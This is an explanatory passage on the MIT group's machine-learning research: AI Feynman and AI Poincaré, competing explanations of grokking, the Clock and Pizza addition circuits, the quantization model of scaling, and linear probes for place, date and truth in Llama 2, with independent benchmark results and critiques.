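The original program's obvious weakness was noise, which real measurements always contain. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) addressed this by no longer seeking a single correct formula. The new program keeps every formula for which it has found no alternative that is both simpler and more accurate, a set known as the Pareto frontier. It measures complexity and error in bits. For example, the formula $mv^2/2$ has a complexity of about 13.6 bits: six symbols from an alphabet of four at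 2 bits each, plus 1.6 bits for the number 2. Given data on kinetic energy at speeds up to near that of light, the program returned four formulas, including this classical approximation and Einstein's exact expression.

The successor also finds more kinds of structure. The original could detect when two inputs matter only through their sum, difference, product or ratio, while the successor can detect when they matter only through some function $h(x,y)$, even when $h$ is unknown. If $f(x,y,z)=g[h(x,y),z]$, the direction in the $x$–$y$ plane in which $f$ rises fastest doesn't depend on $z$, and the program can check this from the gradients of the trained network. It then has the smaller problem of finding $h$.

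Udrescu and colleagues added noise to the 100 Feynman problems in tenfold steps and reported that the new program still solved 73 of them at a noise level of 0.1, where the old one had solved none. On 12 new equations selected before testing, the old program solved 5 and the new one solved all 12.

### What happened in other people's tests

La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, introduced SRBench, a public benchmark that compared 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems. AI Feynman did much worse there than in its creators' tests. Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, restate its published rates on the Feynman problems:

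| Noise level | Formulas AI Feynman recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8% |
| 0.001 | 33.1% |
| 0.01 | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with 73 out of 100. Differences in data, running time or the way the testers scaled the noise may explain part of the gap, but the independent figures are a better guide for anyone planning to use the program. In a later comparison in *EditSR* (2026), AI Feynman was similarly among the best at recovering exact formulas from clean data but fell behind as noise increased.

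The Feynman problems are also easier than they sound. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, pointed out that in the data, even the speed of light is a variable between 1 and 5. Friction ($F=\mu N$) and the force on an electric charge ($F=qE$) then become the same exercise, multiplying two numbers between 1 and 5, and about a quarter of the problems have such duplicates. The tables also contain no irrelevant columns, whereas someone studying friction might record the contact area and the speed as well. Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt the 120 datasets with realistic values and made a second version with irrelevant variables added, in which AI Feynman solved none of the problems.

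### Symbolic regression in 2025 and 2026

The Feynman equations remained in use after the program lost its lead. They became part of SRBench, which *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes as the field's standard benchmark. Its 2025 edition covers 25 methods, according to Cava Lab's *SRBench* page. *SRBench++* notes that methods that evolve formulas, as Eureqa did, still tended to do best on real-world data in the 2021 comparison.

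Newer programs have outperformed AI Feynman on its own benchmark equations. EditSR, which uses a neural network to propose a formula and then edits it, scores close to 80% on the Feynman problems at every noise level in its creators' tests, although that score includes accurate formulas that are not exact. Irwin and colleagues report that their company's program recovers 74.1% of SRBench's Feynman problems without noise. When several variables are noisy or the data are sparse, the program usually returns nothing.

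Results are worse on less familiar problems. *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 12 methods on 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics, in which most performed poorly. Large language models have probably read the Feynman equations during training and may simply remember them. The LLM-SRBench benchmark tries to prevent this by using rewritten and invented equations, 239 in total according to *SysBio-SR* (2026). *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared methods on 128 of the benchmark's science problems and found that they recovered the right formula less than 10% of the time.

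Researchers still use AI Feynman. One group used it to recover the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine Tables, and *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applied it to the Moon. According to the lunar study, such work still depends on experts to prepare the data and above all to choose the coordinates, which was arguably a large part of Kepler's problem too.

### AI Poincaré and conserved quantities

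Physicists often want to know what stays constant in a system before they know its equations. Liu and Tegmark (2020) wrote *AI Poincaré*, a program that counts these conserved quantities using only a recording of the system's motion.

The position and velocity of a weight bouncing on a spring can be plotted as a point in a plane. As the weight bounces, the point goes round a closed curve. The curve has one dimension, one fewer than the plane, because one quantity, the energy, is conserved, and this keeps the point on the curve. More generally, if $N$ numbers describe the state of a system and its trajectory fills a surface of $s$ dimensions, there are $N-s$ conserved quantities.

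Measuring $s$ is hard when the surface is curved and the data are finite. AI Poincaré moves a point on the trajectory by a small random step in any direction. A neural network trained to undo such steps then pulls the point back towards the surface, removing the part of the movement that left the surface and keeping the part along it. After 10,000 repetitions, the points hardly vary in the directions in which a conservation law forbids movement. The size of the random step matters because very small steps pick up only noise and large ones are affected by the surface's curvature.

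Liu and Tegmark tried this on five simulated systems, including a double pendulum and three bodies attracting one another, and got the right number of conserved quantities for all five. They then gave the data to AI Feynman, which found formulas for 10 of the 13 quantities. It missed the total energy of the three bodies and the total energy of the pendulum in large swings, which have the two longest formulas of the 13.

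The count applies to a particular trajectory and may not hold for the whole system. When Liu and Tegmark released the double pendulum from about 65 degrees, the program reported three conserved quantities, although only energy is conserved in general. The pendulum had entered a repeating orbit, so its trajectory was a simple loop in a four-dimensional space. Liu and Tegmark present this as a bonus because the program had discovered the orbit, but a user who didn't know the physics could mistake the two extra quantities for new laws. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) starts from a system's differential equations instead of a recording, and notes that earlier methods could not guarantee finding every conservation law.

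### "Intelligible intelligence"

Tegmark saw these programs as safety research as well as physics. On his Future of Life Institute page, he writes that the best chance of beneficial AGI involves replacing black-box neural networks with "intelligible intelligence", meaning systems whose workings people can understand and ideally prove things about. He lists the MIT group's automatic discovery of formulas, invariants and hidden symmetries as steps towards this goal.

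AI Feynman is a small example of the plan. It first trains a neural network, because neural networks are good at fitting data that nobody understands yet. It then probes the network, extracts a formula that anyone can read, and discards the network. One can see from Newton's formula for gravity that doubling the distance always cuts the force to a quarter, while a million test runs of the original network could only suggest this. The group later sought the same advantage by designing networks that are easier to read (Kolmogorov–Arnold networks) and by extracting whole programs from trained networks.

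The functions that AI Feynman's networks had learned were short formulas, but there is no reason to expect a short formula for most of what a language model learns, such as the names of a country's rivers. Some functions in physics have no short formula either. Irwin and colleagues gave seven symbolic regression programs data on the Fresnel integral, which appears in optics and has no finite formula in ordinary functions. Each program returned a formula anyway. Six matched the data to within 3.4%, but just outside the range of the data all seven were wrong by between 27% and 167%. A person could have read any of those formulas and proved things about it, but the proofs would not have held for the integral.

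In a statement on the broader impact of AI Feynman 2.0, Udrescu and colleagues warn that people may trust a formula too much when they extend it to untested conditions. They see a greater risk in the method succeeding, because better tools for finding formulas and programs could bring about AGI sooner, before anyone knows how to manage it safely. More hopefully, they say that powerful AI will probably be safer if people understand something of how it works. They do not estimate which effect is larger.

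## 2022–2023: Grokking and how networks acquire skills

AI Feynman used neural networks as tools and discarded them once it had a formula. In 2022 the group began studying the networks themselves, starting with grokking, a puzzling phenomenon reported by researchers at OpenAI.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. Each number was an abstract symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all of the training half right in under 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the test half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of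 it right. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called the late jump "grokking".

They found that the delay grew quickly as they removed training data. On one table, when the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% raised the typical training time by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. The million-step run didn't use weight decay, so some of the later explanations have trouble accounting for it.

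### Parallelograms in an addition table

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues gave the group's first account of grokking in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). They simplified the network so that it learns a vector $E_a$ for each number $a$, adds the vectors for the two input numbers, and passes the sum to an MLP decoder, which outputs the answer.

Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. The decoder must output 4 for both $E_0+E_4$ and $E_1+E_3$. If it never gives the same output for two different inputs, then

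$$E_0+E_4=E_1+E_3,$$

which makes the four vectors the corners of a parallelogram. The argument needs a perfect fit to the training data as well as this assumption about the decoder. A flexible decoder can violate the assumption by learning separately that two unrelated points both mean 4, and that is what memorising amounts to here.

A small table shows how much these conditions can do. The numbers 0 to 5 have 21 different sums if 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 count as one. Suppose the network trains on seven of them: 0+2, 1+1, 0+4, 1+3, 1+5, 2+4 and 3+3. Then

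$$E_0+E_2=2E_1,\qquad E_0+E_4=E_1+E_3,\qquad E_1+E_5=E_2+E_4=2E_3.$$

Position and scale are arbitrary, so we can set $E_0$ to 0 and $E_1$ to 1. The first equation gives $E_2=2$ and the second gives $E_4=E_3+1$. Substituting both into $E_2+E_4=2E_3$ gives $E_3=3$, so $E_4=4$ and $E_5=5$. The network has to place the numbers in order, evenly spaced along a line, although that order was not part of its input.

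It can now answer 2 + 2, because $2E_2$ is the same point as $E_1+E_3$. It still can't answer 2 + 3, because the decoder has never seen an example whose answer is 5. Adding 0+5, 1+2, 2+5 and 3+5 to the training set gives this table:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | unknown | unknown | given | inferred | given | given |
| **1** | | given | given | given | inferred | given |
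| **2** | | | inferred | inferred | given | given |
| **3** | | | | given | inferred | given |
| **4** | | | | | inferred | unknown |
| **5** | | | | | | unknown |

The four unknown sums have answers that occur only once in the table, so the network can't infer them from other sums. Modular addition doesn't have this problem, because every answer occurs many times. Its vectors usually form a circle instead of a line.

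For the numbers 0 to 9, which have 55 sums, Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set is to force the vectors onto a line. The probability jumps at about 40% of the table, or 22 sums, and trained networks changed their behaviour at about the same point. To predict the delay, they ignored the decoder and treated the vectors as particles that move so as to reduce

$$\ell=\frac{\text{average of }|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2},$$

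where the average covers all pairs of training sums with equal answers. More data makes the slowest part of this motion faster, which matches OpenAI's observation. The agreement with real networks was only qualitative, though, which is unsurprising for a theory without a decoder.

They put the decoder back by varying its learning rate and weight decay, and sorted the results into four phases according to what the network achieved within 100,000 steps:

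| Phase | Over 90% on training data | Over 90% on new data | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

A fast decoder with little weight decay memorises the answers before the vectors become organised. With too much weight decay, a fast decoder can't fit the training data. On a map of these settings, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking comes from badly chosen settings, and they eliminated it in a transformer by randomly switching off parts of the decoder during training.

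### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

Three of the same researchers, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), soon proposed a more general cause in *Omnigrok*, based on the overall size of the weights, $w=\sqrt{\sum_i\theta_i^2}$. They trained networks with $w$ fixed at various values and plotted the final losses against it. The training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and then flat near zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at some size $w_c$. A network with weights well above $w_c$ can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data.

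A network that starts there quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so it barely moves the weights any further, and weight decay of strength $\gamma$ slowly shrinks them:

$$w(t)\approx w_0e^{-\gamma t},\qquad t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

If the weights start at twice the right size, the delay is about 690 steps when they shrink by 0.1% per step and about 6,900 when they shrink by 0.01%. In a transformer learning modular addition, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude.

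Most networks don't grok, on this account, because they start with small enough weights and have plenty of data. Liu and colleagues reversed both conditions by cutting the MNIST collection of handwritten digits from 60,000 training images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. The network then learned to recognize new digits long after it had fitted the training set. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its data within 100 steps but started improving on new reviews only around step 1,000, a weaker effect than in arithmetic. With 200 molecules and initial weights three times the usual size, the error in predicting a property of new molecules dropped sharply around step 10,000.

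They also eliminated grokking in modular addition, where it occurs without such tricks. They started the transformer's weights at 0.8 times their usual size and held them at that size throughout training, and accuracy on training and new data rose almost together. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it changed both the weights' starting size and whether that size could change during training, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

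They argued that networks grok arithmetic when their weights start at ordinary sizes because the decoder needs larger weights while the vectors representing numbers are disordered. For numbers modulo $p$, it has to learn something like $p^2$ separate cases with disordered vectors, compared with about $p$ once they are ordered. The weights grow during memorisation and end up too large for the ordered solution.

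Liu and colleagues observed the U shape but concede that they haven't proved it universal. A bigger problem is that their formula gives an infinite delay without weight decay, yet their molecule network and OpenAI's million-step network both grokked without it. They infer that something else in the training procedure must have had an effect similar to weight decay.

### Rival explanations

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also relied on weight decay but gave a reason why it should favour the general solution. In their account, the network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, which is slower to learn. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every example it has to store, while the generalising circuit stays equally efficient. Above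 a critical amount of data, weight decay therefore gradually replaces the memorising circuit with the generalising one.

Varma and colleagues used this theory to make predictions that nobody had tested. They predicted that a network that had already grokked should go back to memorising if it was trained further on a dataset below the critical size. They observed this effect and called it "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they predicted and found a late improvement that stopped short of full accuracy, at 83% in their example. These successful predictions support the theory more strongly than fitting an explanation to known results would, at least for networks trained with weight decay.

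Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, challenged the weight-size account directly. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They explained this by a change in how the network learns. Early in training, its output is close to

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

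where $w$ now stands for the whole list of weights and $w_0$ for their starting values. The network fits the data by recombining whatever features its random starting weights happened to provide, which researchers call lazy training. Only later does it learn new features suited to the task.

Large starting weights make training lazy, which would explain the pattern in *Omnigrok*. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant also makes training lazy, and Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by changing that constant alone. The size of the weights therefore seems to be one cause of laziness rather than the underlying cause of grokking. But laziness may not fully explain grokking either, since *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reported grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models that don't learn features in this sense.

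Another explanation of grokking involves rounding errors. Networks that choose among several answers usually turn their scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, a step called softmax. Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after memorisation, training mostly scales up the scores in this way, by enlarging the weights. This delays useful learning and can eventually stop learning altogether. When the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17, the exponential of each other score is only $e^{-17}\approx 0.00000004$ times that of the correct one. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is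 zero and the correct answers no longer provide any signal for learning.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had only memorised then grokked without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially as they did so. In another experiment they removed the part of each training step that merely rescales the weights, using

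$$\nabla_\perp L=\nabla L-\frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

in place of the usual gradient $\nabla L$. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% on new examples within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorising. On this view weight decay works because it opposes the useless rescaling.

The rounding problem seems to be real, and *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) has since divided it into two types. But it can't explain every case of grokking, because the MNIST experiment in *Omnigrok* and Kumar and colleagues' counterexample both used a squared-error loss, which doesn't involve softmax and can't be reduced indefinitely by enlarging the network's scores.

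### What survives of the weight-size explanation

Networks have grokked while their weights grew, so shrinking weights are not necessary for grokking, and the simple version of the *Omnigrok* explanation does not hold in general. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as widely observed but the causal role of weight size as unclear.

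Later work better supports the narrower claim that, when weight decay is the main force acting after memorisation, its strength largely sets the delay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in a form of linear regression with weight decay and bounded the delay in terms of the training settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines this with the lazy-training account. In the combined account, the network first fits the data lazily and then drifts slowly towards a better solution, and weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift.

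The group's practical conclusion, that grokking results from the training settings and that better settings can remove it, has held up best. Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation. The settings that matter vary from case to case. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. In that model, the delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the signal strength, regularisation (such as weight decay) and the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody had proposed a unified explanation as of August 2026.

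### The Clock and the Pizza

Knowing when a network stops memorising doesn't reveal what rule it has learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out the rule in one small transformer trained on modular addition. It added numbers as angles, much as moving a clock's hour hand 3 hours past 10 o'clock gives 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues, including Tegmark, investigated whether other networks use the same method, using networks that added numbers modulo 59.

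In both of the methods they describe, the network places each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos \omega a,\sin \omega a)$, where $\omega=2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. The Clock method then adds the angles using identities such as

$$\cos \omega(a+b)=\cos \omega a\cos \omega b-\sin \omega a\sin \omega b.$$

This requires multiplying numbers from one input by numbers from the other. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, can do that. Multiplication is harder for a network without attention.

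The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 0 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre, which points halfway between 12 and 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which amounts to choosing a slice of pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from nodes that replace negative numbers with zero.

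The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

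The two methods give each candidate answer $c$ a different score:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos \omega(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos \omega(a+b-c).$$

Because of the extra factor, the score of the correct answer in the Pizza method depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means that the score depends only on that distance. Their network without working attention scored 0.17 and their standard transformer 0.85. They also tested whether small changes to the first and second inputs affect the scores in the same way, as they should if the network averages the inputs but generally not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99.37% in the network without working attention and 33.36% in the standard transformer. So the network without working attention was using the Pizza method and the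 standard transformer was using the Clock.

Both networks answered every sum correctly, so testing their answers could not have distinguished them. Examining their internals could also mislead, because both arranged the numbers in circles. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a rough fit.

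Which method a network learned also depended on its width and the strength of its attention. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention strength, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many networks used neither method. Among the transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer had arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had. Some had used lines or three-dimensional curves, whose workings the researchers left for later study. Because the designs were deliberately varied, these percentages don't show how common each method is in ordinary transformers, but they do show that finding the textbook method in one network is poor evidence that another uses it. The group later had to examine addition in language models separately.

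### Skills as quanta

Networks can learn single skills abruptly, yet a large model's average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as developers add parameters or data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that what a model learns comes in units called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. On this account, a model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

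Suppose that predicting a word requires exactly one quantum, and that the $k$-th most common quantum is the one needed with probability

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},\qquad \zeta(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k^{-s}.$$

Dividing by $\zeta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the loss be $a$ where the model has the necessary quantum and $b$ where it doesn't. After the model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

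$$L_n=a\sum_{k\le n}p_k+b\sum_{k>n}p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k .$$

Replacing the last sum with an integral gives

$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

For example, take $\alpha=1$, $a=0$ and $b=1$. The probabilities are then 0.608, 0.152, 0.068 and so on, and the loss is whatever probability remains:

| Quanta learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.0579 |
| 100 | 0.00605 |
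| 1,000 | 0.000608 |

After the first few quanta, each tenfold increase in their number cuts the loss almost exactly tenfold. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the loss falls more slowly with the amount of data $D$, as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, because it takes more data to supply enough examples of the rarer skills.

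Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask required the network to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the quanta into the data.

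The researchers then ran a harder test on language, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent individual tokens). The loss of the six smaller models fell with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-0.083}$, or about 17% for each tenfold increase in size, but the largest didn't fit the curve. Given this result, the theory predicts that the frequency of the $k$th most common quantum is proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. To estimate these frequencies, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions would respond similarly to changes in the model's weights. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The size of the $k$th largest group fell roughly as $k^{-1.24}$, more steeply than predicted.

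Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly. A slope of −1.24 would mean that ten times the parameters cut the loss by 42%, not 17%. The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theory can explain this if those tokens depend on several quanta, but so can a theory that all learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

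*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the 2023 model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. In the 2023 model, the time needed to learn the $k$-th skill grows as $k^{\alpha+1}$. The 2025 paper proposes an alternative for modern training methods, the Domino model, in which this time grows only in proportion to $k$.

Michaud and colleagues hoped that people could understand a network by listing its quanta, and perhaps then translate the quanta into something like code that runs without the network. This is close to the group's plan for verifiable AI. "The Clock and the Pizza" suggests that the list wouldn't be enough, because two networks with the same skill may need different translations.

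## 2023–2024: Maps, dates and truth inside language models

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argued that translation software had no idea there was a physical world. In October 2023, two papers he co-wrote examined related questions in Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had released for anyone to download. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for places and dates in the models' activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a sign of whether a sentence was true. Both papers used linear probes, and critics have mostly argued about what such probes can show.

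### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run a list of names through the language model and record its activations for each name at one layer. They put these into a table $A$ with one row per name, and put the known answers, such as latitudes, into $Y$. The language model itself doesn't change. The probe is a set of weights $W$ chosen to minimise

$$\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W=(A^TA+\lambda I)^{-1}A^TY.$$

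The first term is the probe's error, and the second penalises large weights. The largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 activations per layer, so without the penalty the probe could easily fit chance patterns in its training data.

Suppose that a network had only two activations, and that researchers knew the latitudes of three places:

| Place | Activations | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 20 |
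| Q | (0, 1) | 30 |
| R | (1, 1) | 50 |

With $\lambda=0$ the formula gives weights of 20 and 30, so the probe multiplies the first activation by 20 and the second by 30, then adds the results. If we draw the activations as points in a plane, (20, 30) is the direction in which predicted latitude rises fastest. With $\lambda=1$ the weights shrink to 16.25 and 21.25. These smaller weights fit the three places worse, but shrinking the weights would help in a larger, noisier table.

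The researchers then test the probe on places it wasn't trained on. For a place with activations (1.5, 0.5), the probe without a penalty predicts 45 degrees. The usual score, $R^2$, compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

### A map from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They fed each name to the model, usually with nothing else, and recorded the activations at its last token. These are the scores on unseen names, using activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers:

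| Names | Number | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
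| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small MLP barely helped, raising the largest model's score on world places from 0.911 to 0.926. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the scores.

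Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce this map even if the model had no map. If the model only had a separate feature for each country, such as "is in Peru", the probe could learn from its training data to add Peru's latitude whenever that feature was present. The geography would then come from the probe, which would place every Peruvian town at the centre of Peru.

They checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put that place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out whole New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to random guessing, but leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction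 from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography itself.

### How much of the map is in the words

A much simpler explanation is that places near each other appear in similar sentences. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear together. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

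These probes scored 0.50 to 0.59 on the coordinates of world places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, although no network had processed the names. Some of the clues to location are odd, with names of eastern places closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places closer to American universities such as Purdue.

The smallest Llama 2 model scored considerably higher, 0.87 and 0.78, when Barenholtz reran it. But someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the average position of that country's places, would score about 0.96. A high $R^2$ on this dataset is therefore not evidence that a model represents location more finely than by country. Vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, which are separate for places that share a name, scored 0.79 on coordinates and nearly matched the Llama model on year of death. Their median error for places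 was much larger, at 2,448 km compared with Llama's 758 km.

Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the training data, and every method then did worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the Llama probe's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees, roughly the gap between New York and Delhi. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas cannot learn how the model's coordinates translate into degrees there.

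Another of Barenholtz's experiments did find that Llama has some information about where places lie within a country that simple word associations don't explain. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its predictions still correlated with the true positions within countries, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the activations shared with static word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz concludes that accurate probes can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

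### Does the model use its map?

A probe might find information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that tracked location or date fairly well by themselves. They altered a few of these neurons in the smallest model. One neuron correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values while the model completed a sentence saying a work "was written in 19…", the predicted decade changed. Switching off one "space neuron" hurt predictions of climate codes for tropical places most, and switching off another made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna.

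These results, which static word vectors can't explain, show that the model uses something related to time and place. They don't show that it uses a map, because a neuron that responds to tropical climates would produce the first of the two space results without representing latitude. A full world model would also let the system work out consequences, such as which of two cities a traveller going north would reach first. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that their findings underlie such a model. The 2017 claim in *Life 3.0* now looks too broad to apply to Llama 2, though these experiments can't determine whether the model understands that the places exist.

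### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents the truth of very different sentences in the same way. They wrote sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, for example "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In some sets they inserted "not", and in others they joined two statements with "and" or "or". They also tested on messier statements from earlier work.

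To find where the model keeps this information, Marks and Tegmark gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Replacing the activations around the full stop at the end of the statement shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE". They inferred that the model summarises the statement there and trained their probes on those activations.

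Their preferred probe needs no gradual training. They average the activations of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and subtract:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}.$$

After centring the data, they classify a statement as true if $p(x)$ is above one half. The standard alternative, logistic regression, chooses the direction that best separates true and false statements. If an unrelated feature overlaps with truth, this can tilt the probe away from the direction the language model uses.

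In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Results were poorer in the smallest model, whose activations for number statements clustered by superficial properties, such as whether the statement contained "eighty".

### The trouble with "not"

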